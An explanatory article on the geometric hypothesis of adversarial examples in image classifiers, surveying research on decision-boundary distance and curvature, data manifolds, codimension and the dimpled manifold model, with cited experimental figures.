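# The geometric hypothesis of adversarial perturbations: changes that image networks register and people do not

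## What the geometric hypothesis claims

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most research on the effect concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture a label such as "school bus". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that networks with high accuracy on ordinary photographs fail on altered copies that people cannot tell from the originals. Biggio and colleagues found the same weakness independently that year, according to *The dimpled Manifold Model*. The geometric hypothesis is a family of explanations for this weakness.

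In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When the researchers added a faint pattern in which people can see no meaningful structure, the network labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. (Both percentages are from the original figure, reprinted in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.) The pattern changed each colour value by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can hold. The network uses 32-bit numbers, which allow much finer steps, and according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture.

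The hypothesis makes two claims about such a perturbation:

1. It moves the image a long way, or across a border, in the geometry that the network uses.
2. The same move is negligible in human perception.

Either claim can be true without the other. Painting stripes on a horse makes a large difference to both a network and a person, while very faint random noise usually makes no difference to either. Adversarial perturbations are unusual because both claims seem to be true of them, and their direction matters more than their size. In an early test on handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 left it at 51%.

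Those figures appear in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, the slides of a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. The slides also contain an early version of the two-part idea. The speaker reasoned that if a network can distinguish two images and people cannot, then the "human perceptual feature space is very different from the network's feature space". Goodfellow and his co-authors made a similar point a month later. Computer-vision researchers often used distance inside a network to approximate perceived difference, and that practice looks doubtful if a network assigns two images that nobody can tell apart to different classes.

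Part of the first claim is true by definition, because an image whose label changed must have crossed a border between labels. The claim explains something only if it also accounts for why either the border was so near or such a small change moved the image so far, and why people barely register changes in the directions that lead there.

### Images as points

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. If each number is a coordinate running from 0 to 1, the image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube called pixel space. A perturbation δ is an arrow in that space from the original image x to the changed image x + δ.

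Researchers usually measure the length of a perturbation δ in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). Both belong to the family of ℓp norms, (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). The perturbation budget, ε, is the greatest length an attacker may use.

The classifier computes a score for each class at every point in pixel space and assigns the label with the highest score. This divides the space into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the two leading classes tie. An attack is a search for a short vector that moves an image across this boundary.

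Gradients make the search easy. An attacker with access to the network can calculate how a slight change in each pixel value would affect the network's error, then shift every value in the direction that raises it. Goodfellow et al. did this in a single step, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the error on the correct label, which moves every value up or down by exactly ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns the image to within the budget after each one.

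Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the attacker's budget. Nobody can check every perturbation, so the published figure is the share still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried, and the true share may be lower. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered test images and 0% robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

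That budget allows each colour value to move by eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit file, or about 0.031. If all 3,072 values move by the full amount, the ℓ2 length of the arrow is 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.74. For comparison, take two points at random in the cube. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so the squared distance between the points averages 3072/6 = 512, and the distance is about 22.6. The largest perturbation within the budget therefore covers about a thirteenth of the distance between two random points. The fraction is the same for bigger pictures, because both lengths grow with the square root of the number of coordinates. (Random points look like television static, so 22.6 says how roomy the cube is. It is not the typical distance from a cat to a dog.)

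Almost every point in the cube of possible images looks like static. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have related values, which rules out nearly all combinations. Researchers therefore picture natural images as lying near a thin, low-dimensional sheet inside pixel space, called the data manifold. The classifier is trained only on labelled examples near this sheet, but it assigns a label to every point in the cube.

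A network computes in layers, and the outputs of the units in one layer are also a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in that layer's activation space. The layers stretch some directions and shrink others, so a change that is small in pixel space can be large in activation space. Some versions of the hypothesis concern a short step over a nearby boundary in pixel space and others concern a long move in activation space, so evidence for one version does not automatically support the other.

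### What people notice

The second claim depends on a measure of what people notice, and the ℓp norms are a poor one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that people barely notice when a whole picture shifts sideways by one pixel, yet for most images the change is large in every ℓp norm. Two altered copies at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can also look dramatically different from each other, and Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, notes that erasing a few important edges changes an image little in the norm but greatly in appearance. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, had already objected to using the norms to measure perceptual similarity.

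An experiment in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) suggests that no choice of p makes the ℓp norm match what people notice. Participants viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and strengthened a perturbation until the picture looked just noticeably different. Of 68 recruits, 42 passed the attention checks. Two of the perturbations changed exactly 288 red values, all by the same number of steps. One scattered the changes across the picture and the other placed them around the animal's eyes. If n values each change by a steps, the ℓp norm is a × n^(1/p), so the two perturbations have equal norms at the same a, whatever p is. If the norm measured how noticeable a change is, people would notice both at the same a. Instead, for the cat, the median person noticed the scattered change at 62 steps and the change around the eyes at 37.

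The ℓ∞ norm, used for the usual budget, did badly in another comparison. People noticed a change to a small rectangle in the middle of the cat picture at 35 steps, and to a much larger rectangle at 12. The ℓ3 norm fit the data best overall, but still left a good deal of variation. Disagreement between people does not seem to explain the failure. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) asked twenty people to choose the five altered images closest to an original. The choices were consistent across people and differed from a ranking by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of all the changes.

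Sen and colleagues also compared what people noticed with how a network responded, which bears on both halves of the hypothesis. They took the images that people had marked as just noticeably different and calculated how far each had moved in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, the network that their adversarial perturbations targeted. For the macaw, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for a PGD perturbation. Both changes were just noticeable to people, but the PGD perturbation moved the image more than seven times as far in the network. This is a reason not to use network distance as a measure of visibility, as the researchers argued, and it is also roughly what the geometric hypothesis predicts. The number of pixel values changed does not seem to explain the gap. The adversarial perturbations altered far more values than the dots did, but they also produced much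 larger distances than a non-adversarial perturbation that changed every value in the picture. The experiment covered only three photographs and one network.

Distances computed with a different network matched human perception more closely. Laidlaw and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested LPIPS, a learned distance that compares two images through a network's activations. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet, an older image network, correlated at 0.94 with how often people could perceive the change. This suggests that network geometry and human perception have something in common, though much depends on the network, the layers, and whether the attack targeted that network.

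Invisibility need not be part of the definition of an adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues note that the literature has no consistent definition, and they define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, give a reason for leaving imperceptibility out: including it would rule out by definition any adversarial example that works on people. Their own experiment, with visible perturbations and very brief displays, suggests that some do. The second claim of the hypothesis is therefore empirical. Its strong version is that people cannot detect the change, and its weaker version is that they may detect some speckling but still see a panda. People can notice changes to a picture that are much too small to make them name a different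 object, so evidence that refutes the strong version may leave the weaker one standing.

### Where the geometry might lie

Szegedy and colleagues found their examples by looking for the smallest change that would make a network return a wrong label of their choosing. In one set of pictures, the label was always "ostrich". The same altered images often fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data, so the fault was not specific to one network. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples lie in pockets of pixel space, which they compared to the rational numbers. The pockets would be so improbable that a test set almost never contains an image from one, yet so widely spread that almost every image is near one.

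Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison into a working example. A classifier meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones answers "positive" for positive irrationals and negative rationals, and "negative" for everything else. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability one, so the classifier will almost surely get every number in a random test right. Yet it is wrong on every rational number, and there are rationals arbitrarily close to every number. The analogy shows that a classifier can have perfect test accuracy and still be vulnerable at every input. Tanay and Griffin object that it does not explain why training would give a deep network such a strange rule.

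Later versions of the hypothesis try to supply the missing mechanism, and they put it in different places.

- **The decision boundary.** Tanay and Griffin argue that the boundary tilts until it runs close to the images, along directions in which the images themselves hardly vary.
- **The data.** Natural images contain patterns that predict the class and that people cannot perceive, part of what some researchers call the inherent geometry of the data.
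- **High-dimensional space.** Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies near its surface, so, as David Choi suggested at the 2014 reading group, most images may be close to some boundary.
- **The class regions.** Salvatore and colleagues find that the set of inputs a network confidently assigns to one class, its perceptual manifold, fills so much of pixel space that every image lies near it.
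- **The network's internal features.** A layer that stores more features than it has dimensions must let their directions overlap, so a small push can disturb several features together.

Salvatore and colleagues use the phrase "geometric hypothesis" only for their own version, but all five versions have the same two-part form. They can overlap, since a boundary might tilt towards the images partly because the space has so many dimensions. But they differ over the remedy. If the dimension of pixel space were enough by itself to cause the problem, no change in training could remove it, but training can change the size of a class region or the angle of a boundary.

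Accounts of the subject often present one of these versions as the standard explanation, but the choice of version has changed over time. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) described a consensus that networks were overfitting, or memorising accidental noise in their training images. Buckner argued that new experiments had overturned this view in favour of real but imperceptible patterns in the data. Two years later Borji wrote that a consensus was emerging around those patterns, which researchers call non-robust features because a small perturbation can reverse them. In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues surveyed the same literature and found no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. They also criticised several older theories, including the theory that adversarial examples arise only because networks are unreliable away from the data manifold.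 If that were true, there would be none on the manifold, but other researchers have found some there.

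## Decision boundaries that pass close to every image

The version that places the fault in the decision boundary has the simplest argument of the five, and that argument does not require a neural network.

### Many small changes that add up

A simple classifier can tell sevens from threes by computing one score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and answering "seven" when the score is above a threshold. Each weight wᵢ sets how much the pixel value xᵢ counts, and in which direction. Adding a perturbation η to the image changes the score by w·η. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε, the score rises most when they add ε to every value with a positive weight and subtract ε from every value with a negative weight, so η = ε·sign(w). Each of these changes adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, and together they add εmn, where m is the average of |wᵢ|.

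Random noise of the same strength does much less. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε. About half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical size of the remainder is ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which is about εm√n when the weights are similar in size. The chosen pattern therefore moves the score about √n times as far as the random one. Many networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. For them n is 150,528 and √n is about 388. Both patterns alter every colour value by the same amount, but one has 388 times the effect. (Real weights vary in size, which lowers the figure a little. If they follow a bell curve, it is about 310.)

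Goodfellow and colleagues made the εmn argument in the paper with the panda and tested it on a linear classifier that separates handwritten threes from sevens. They changed each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that most increased the classifier's error, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read digits with that much distortion, and the added pattern does not look related to threes or sevens. The researchers also trained a deep network on randomly perturbed digits, but it still got 86.2% of adversarial digits wrong, hardly better than the 89.4% for a network without that training.

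They then suggested that deep networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear". Designers prefer units that respond nearly linearly because they make networks easier to train. The main evidence was that the one-step attack, which is exact only for a linear model, also worked on deep networks. One of them misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images, with an average confidence of 96.6%. Radial basis function networks are very non-linear and respond strongly only to inputs close to a stored template. One of these misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%. The researchers could not train deeper models of this kind to fit even the training images well.

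The linear argument gives the change in the score, but whether that change is enough to cross the threshold depends on where the score started. For a linear classifier, the shortest distance from an image x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, measured along w, where b sets the threshold and ‖w‖₂ is the ℓ2 length of the weights. If an image's score is far enough from the threshold, a small perturbation cannot change its label, however many pixels it has. The argument is therefore incomplete without an explanation of why real images have scores so close to the threshold relative to the size of the weights. Tanay and Griffin's claim that the boundary tilts towards the images is one attempt at an explanation.

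### One step or several

If a network were exactly linear, no attack could improve on the single step. In practice, attacks that take several steps find shorter perturbations, so the scores of real networks must curve. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced one such attack. The attack replaces each class score with its linear approximation at the image, which turns the surrounding boundaries into flat planes, and computes the shortest step to the nearest plane. It takes that step, calculates a new approximation at the new point, and repeats until the label changes.

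On small images, DeepFool's perturbations were about a fifth as long as those of the one-step attack, and the gap was wider on ImageNet. For GoogLeNet, the average DeepFool perturbation had an ℓ2 length 0.19% that of the image, compared with 4.7% for the one-step attack.

This comparison exaggerates the curvature because the researchers measured the one-step attack by the ℓ2 norm, although it is designed for the ℓ∞ norm. They also gave it a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool fitted its perturbation to each image. When they measured both attacks by the ℓ∞ norm, on four small networks, DeepFool's advantage shrank to a factor of two to three. DeepFool also usually needed fewer than three steps, so a straight-line approximation is fairly good, at least over such short distances. It can fail badly further away. On some datasets, the one-step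 attack never reached a 100% success rate, even with a very large ε.

The objection refutes the claim that networks are simply linear, but most of the local picture still holds. In *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) point out that a highly non-linear function can have a perfectly flat decision boundary, the surface where the scores are equal. The scores can still vary in complicated ways on either side of it.

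### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

The curvature of a line at a point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the line best there, so a tight bend has a high curvature and a straight line has a curvature of zero. The curvature of a surface in a given direction is the curvature of the line made by slicing through the surface in that direction. The boundary in CIFAR-10's pixel space has 3,071 mutually perpendicular directions along it, so describing its shape at a point takes 3,071 numbers, called the principal curvatures. By convention, curvature is positive where the boundary curves towards the image, like the inside of a bowl, and negative where it curves away.

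The decision boundary looks flat in random directions. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that if the boundary is flat enough, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes an image's label, where d is the number of dimensions in pixel space. This is because a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest route to the boundary. If an attacker may search only within a random subspace, a slice of pixel space with m dimensions, the shortest perturbation that works is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest in the whole space. An attacker limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long.

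In tests on four networks, with 1,000 images each and slices containing between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions, the average perturbation was 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as the formula predicted. A perturbation built entirely from shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" changed the network's label for a picture to "pineapple", although the altered picture looked the same as the original. A nearly flat boundary therefore explains how noise can be mostly harmless while adversarial perturbations are very common and varied.

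The boundary does curve in some directions. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated its principal curvatures near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small networks. Most were close to zero, a few were large, and negative values outweighed positive ones. The team then used 100 training images to find 200 directions in which the boundary tended to curve. Near new images, the boundary also curved strongly in the leading directions. A 2018 follow-up, *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, also found that different images largely share their curved directions.

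In Fawzi and colleagues' tests, the part of an adversarial perturbation that lay within the 200 directions had 60% to 64% of the perturbation's length. The figure was 25% for random noise, about what chance predicts (√(200/3072)), and only about 10% for the difference between two randomly chosen images. Noise confined to the 200 directions also changed far more labels than noise that avoided them. The network's answer therefore changes easily along directions in which images differ little from one another.

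Goodfellow and his co-authors thought networks were vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they were too linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, argued that strong positive curvature of the decision boundary in shared directions allows one perturbation to fool a network on most images. The two claims are compatible because the distance to the closest point of the boundary does not depend on whether the boundary is flat or curved there. Curvature affects how quickly the boundary recedes as one turns away from the shortest route. Where the boundary curves towards the image, many other directions also reach it within a short distance.

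### Fifty directions from each image

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how many separate directions lead from an image to a nearby boundary. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, then for the shortest at right angles to both, and so on. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. The search found 50 such directions for every image and stopped there only because the researchers had capped it to save computing time.

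A linear classifier could not produce this result. With ten classes, each image has nine rival classes and so at most nine flat boundaries around it. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, after nine steps of a search like this one, every remaining direction would run parallel to all nine boundaries and never reach them. The search found another 41 directions here because the network's boundary is curved.

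The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, with most of the growth in the first few. In the ordinary network, perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 0.25 reduced accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91% along the first direction and to 10.48% along the tenth. At a length of 0.5, about 1/45 of the distance between two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube, accuracy was zero along all ten. The researchers judged that the perturbations for this network became noticeable only somewhere beyond the fiftieth direction.

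Paiton and colleagues also tested mixtures of these directions, since a boundary could be close along each direction and far away everywhere else. They drew 100 random mixtures for each image and looked for the boundary along each one. The distances again grew smoothly as they added dimensions, although in a minority of cases the boundary between two directions was much further away. The finding is limited because they counted a boundary point only if it was a legal image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. For the ordinary network, this rule could exclude up to 60% of the mixtures, and the excluded boundary points were probably the more distant ones.

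The result is also weaker on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly pure black or white. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images, and in subspaces of only six dimensions the boundary was outside the legal range about 90% of the time. The researchers call the MNIST results largely consistent with the others. That seems fair for the slow growth in distance but less so for the size of the subspaces.

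To measure curvature, they used the shape operator, a tool from differential geometry that describes how the perpendicular to a surface turns as one moves along it. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. The calculation requires smooth scores, so they trained networks with smooth units. They did this calculation for 50 of the images. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. The boundary curved more in the directions that the attack had found than in random ones, and more at points next to an image than at points between two test images. In ordinary networks, the average curvature near images tended to be negative, as Fawzi and his co-authors had found.

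That agreement is useful because Paiton and colleagues think the earlier work used a faulty formula. When they tested the formula on spheres, where every principal curvature should equal 1 divided by the radius, some results were wrong by several orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that the earlier papers may still report the right values for their own networks.

### What adversarial training did to the boundary

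The same study compared ordinary networks with networks of the same design that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images perturbed to fool the network as it trains. This training moved the decision boundary farther from the images. Perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 0.5 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero, but the adversarially trained network's accuracy was still 65.4% along the first direction and 87.2% along the tenth. At a length of 1, its accuracy was 36.33% and 73.57%. The perturbations that fooled the adversarially trained network became noticeable sooner, at about the twentieth direction, as expected given their greater length.

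Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter, especially close to the images and in the directions that attacks use. It had less effect in random directions, where the boundary was already nearly flat. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the choice between a ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70 did.

Networks that resist attack have flatter boundaries than ordinary networks do, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear". If flatness caused the weakness, resistant networks should have more curved boundaries. The finding is consistent with the linear formula, in which the distance to a flat boundary is the score gap divided by the steepness of the score. Training can therefore increase the distance by making the score less steep, without curving the boundary.

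Third, adversarial training changed which classes lay near each image. For each image, the researchers recorded the wrong labels that the 50 directions led to and calculated their entropy, which is higher when the labels are more varied and evenly spread. In ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes, all except birds and ships. Paiton and colleagues take this to mean that a class's neighbours in pixel space depend less on similarity of meaning after such training. The evidence is thin, since in the WideResNet the entropy rose for only six classes, and for cats it rose in one network and fell in the other.

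### Pockets, spikes and broad regions

Paiton and colleagues argue that their measurements support the view that adversarial examples fill dense, continuous regions of pixel space. Goodfellow and colleagues had held this view since 2014, when they increased ε along a single direction and saw the wrong label persist over a wide range. Paiton and colleagues also argue that the measurements refute both Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets and Yu and colleagues' 2019 account that sharp spikes in the boundary cause them.

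An earlier experiment also provides evidence against isolated pockets. Fawzi and colleagues took pairs of images that CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, gave the same label, and looked for a path between them along which the label never changed. In some pairs, one image was a photograph of something else, perturbed until the network gave it that label. They tried 1,000 pairs of each kind and found a path every time, though they could check only sample points along each path. An image perturbed to be labeled "puma" therefore seems to lie in the same connected region as photographs of real pumas. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) extends this work from paths to loops, and reports evidence that any loop within a region can shrink to a point without leaving it.

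The pocket theory is partly right, because a short random perturbation is extremely unlikely to produce an adversarial example. Fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 in pixel space, so only about an eighth of a random perturbation's length lies within them. Adversarial examples can therefore fill broad, connected regions that random noise almost never reaches.

Another possibility is that the boundary comes close to every image because there is so much of it, folded through pixel space. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) presents a way to estimate the boundary's surface area (its "volume", in high dimensions). The method samples points at random and uses the one-step attack to test whether each lies within a small distance of the boundary. The share that do gives the volume of a thin layer around the boundary,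 which is proportional to the surface area if the layer is thin enough.

On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with less boundary were more accurate. Networks with fully connected layers showed no stable pattern. The study compared boundary volume with accuracy on ordinary images and did not test robust accuracy, so it bears on the crumpled-paper idea only indirectly. But if better training leaves less boundary, and highly accurate networks remain easy to fool, then the location of the boundary probably matters more than the amount.

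### Why training would put a boundary there

Saying that the boundary is close to every image restates the first claim of the geometric hypothesis in measurable terms. This explains why noise does so little, why a single gradient guides an attacker so well, and why each image has so many different perturbations. It does not explain why the boundary lies where it does or why people fail to notice the change.

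*The Robustness of Deep Networks* gives a toy example that suggests why decision boundaries might pass close to every image. Every image in one class contains a vertical stripe, and every image in the other contains a horizontal stripe. The images in the first class are also slightly brighter all over than those in the second, by an amount too small to see. A linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, but only by using the brightness. Slightly brightening or darkening the whole image can therefore fool even the linear classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes. A more complex classifier could use the direction of the stripe, and an attacker would have to redraw the stripe to change its answer. Both classifiers would score 100% on any test set drawn from the same images.

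## Directions in which natural images never vary

The classifier that told the striped images apart by brightness made no mistakes, because no image in the training or test set combined one class's stripe with the other class's brightness. The data-manifold view applies the same reasoning to photographs. Natural images lie on a thin sheet, called the data manifold, and training corrects a network's mistakes only near that sheet. Away from it, the network's scores may rise or fall steeply by chance, and an attacker can search for the steepest direction.

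Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, used principal component analysis to estimate how many directions account for most of the variation in natural images. This method finds the perpendicular directions along which a collection of images varies most. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variation and 216 account for 95%. Images do vary slightly in the other 2,856 directions, so "never" is an idealisation, but it makes the theory much simpler. A curved surface can have fewer dimensions than the flat subspace that contains it, and Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural image classes have only about 20.

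### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin explained their version of the hypothesis with a two-dimensional drawing. In a simplified form of it, a horizontal line across a page represents the data manifold, with cats on the left half and dogs on the right. The page represents pixel space, and points off the line are images that never occur in nature. If a vertical boundary through the middle of the line separates the two classes, a cat image must move at least as far as its distance from the midpoint to cross it. If the boundary is rotated about the midpoint until it almost lies along the line, it still meets the line only there, so every cat and dog keeps the right label. But a cat image can now cross the boundary with a short step off the line.

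If an image is a distance a from the midpoint and the boundary makes an angle θ with the line, the shortest distance from the image to the boundary is a × sin θ, or about a/57 when θ is one degree. In a two-dimensional drawing, a small random change would often cross the boundary too, but in thousands of dimensions it rarely would.

Tanay and Griffin measured how far a linear classifier's boundary tilts from that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which lies halfway between the average images of the two classes. They showed that tilting the boundary along a direction in which the images hardly vary can bring adversarial examples arbitrarily close to the original images without affecting accuracy.

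Explaining adversarial perturbations by directions in which natural images never vary fills a gap in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. Tanay and Griffin pointed out that adding pixels increases the classifier's score as fast as it increases the change an attacker can make to that score. They enlarged handwritten threes and sevens from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits required a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The ℓ2 length of the images increased by about the same factor, and the distortion looked no fainter.

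One experiment used two classes of images for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise, so the smallest change that brought an image to the decision boundary turned the right half grey, which people also see as halfway between the classes.

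Tanay and Griffin blamed the tilt on overfitting. A boundary can fit a few unusual training images by tilting along a direction that makes no difference to the rest. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, discourages this. With strong regularisation, their classifier became more like the nearest-centroid classifier and its adversarial examples were weakest, but less regularisation gave a lower error rate on the digits. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training also removes the tilt, which would explain why the adversarial examples of networks trained this way lie closer to the data manifold.

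### How much room there is off the manifold

A k-dimensional manifold in a d-dimensional space has codimension d − k, the number of independent directions that lead off it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argued in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that high codimension is a key reason adversarial examples are so common. To resist every perturbation up to length ε, a classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and this tube has all d dimensions even if the manifold has far fewer.

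Suppose training guarantees the right label in a ball of radius ε around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for a fixed number of images, these balls cover a shrinking share of the tube of points within ε of the surface on which the images lie. The share approaches zero as the codimension, the number of directions perpendicular to the surface, grows. For a two-dimensional surface of area A in d dimensions and n training images, the share is at most (2/d) × (nπε²/A), provided the tube does not run into itself. Even if n discs of radius ε have twice the total area of the surface, the balls fill at most 0.13% of the tube in 3,072 dimensions. The share is so small because nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge, and a ball reaches that edge only directly above its centre. A network may still be right outside the balls, but its training does not guarantee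 it.

To test the effect of codimension, they placed two concentric circles, with 1,000 training points on each, in spaces of more and more dimensions. The robustness of ordinary networks fell steadily on average, although the circles themselves had not changed. The researchers also measured how many one-step adversarial perturbations pointed within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. Most did, but in a large space most random directions do too:

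| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99% |

The last column follows from the geometry of random directions and is not in the paper. The perturbations clearly tend toward perpendicular directions only when the codimension is low, and the perpendicular directions include the direct route to the other circle. The fall in robustness is better evidence for the theory than the angles are.

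High codimension alone cannot make a classifier vulnerable, because some classifiers cope with it. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the closest training image, was almost perfectly accurate on the networks' adversarial examples at every codimension. This is because a step straight off a well-sampled sheet usually leaves the same training image closest. On MNIST, an attack designed for this classifier fooled it, but the altered digits began to look like the class the attacker wanted. High codimension gives an attacker more directions off the sheet, but whether moving along them changes the label depends on how the classifier labels the space around the sheet.

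### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed that training moves the decision boundary towards the data. In their simplest example, the data manifold is a flat horizontal square halfway up a cube, with clusters of red and blue training points arranged on it like a chessboard. In the network they trained, the boundary lay almost flat against the square, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, instead of forming the vertical walls one might expect between them.

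In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. In the quick "clinging" phase, the decision boundary moves close to the manifold of natural images, because each correction pushes it towards training points on its wrong side. In the slower "dimpling" phase, it bends just far enough to put each point on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough if the network's scores change steeply perpendicular to the manifold, but they leave every image close to the boundary. The model also explains why a perturbation that changes the network's label from cat to guacamole does not look green and mushy. The perturbation is roughly perpendicular to the direction in which pictures of guacamole lie, and it spreads tiny changes over thousands of pixel values.

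The evidence is clearest in two and three dimensions, where we can watch the decision boundary move. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This fits the two phases, but the distance was already small before training.

For real images, Shamir and colleagues had to estimate the manifold. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, and estimated the manifold's directions from how the rebuilt image changed when they varied the code slightly. On CIFAR-10, an attack confined to these directions needed a perturbation 6.2 times as long as an unrestricted attack did, while an attack that avoided them needed one only 1% longer than the unrestricted attack.

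How strongly this suggests that the vulnerable directions lie off the manifold depends on how the ratio compares with chance. Fawzi and colleagues' formula gives an expected ratio of √(d/m) if the manifold's m dimensions are a random slice of the d dimensions of pixel space. A random perturbation is also longer than the part of it that lies in the slice by roughly this factor, on average.

| Images | Manifold dimensions | Ratio expected by chance | Perturbation ÷ its on-manifold part | On-manifold attack ÷ unrestricted attack |
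| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the perturbations pointed away from the manifold more than chance predicts, and the difference was small. On MNIST, they pointed along it more than chance predicts. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that most vectors are almost perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold. The results support the weaker claim that an attacker does not need the manifold's directions, but they do little to show that training made the network especially sensitive to changes in the other directions.

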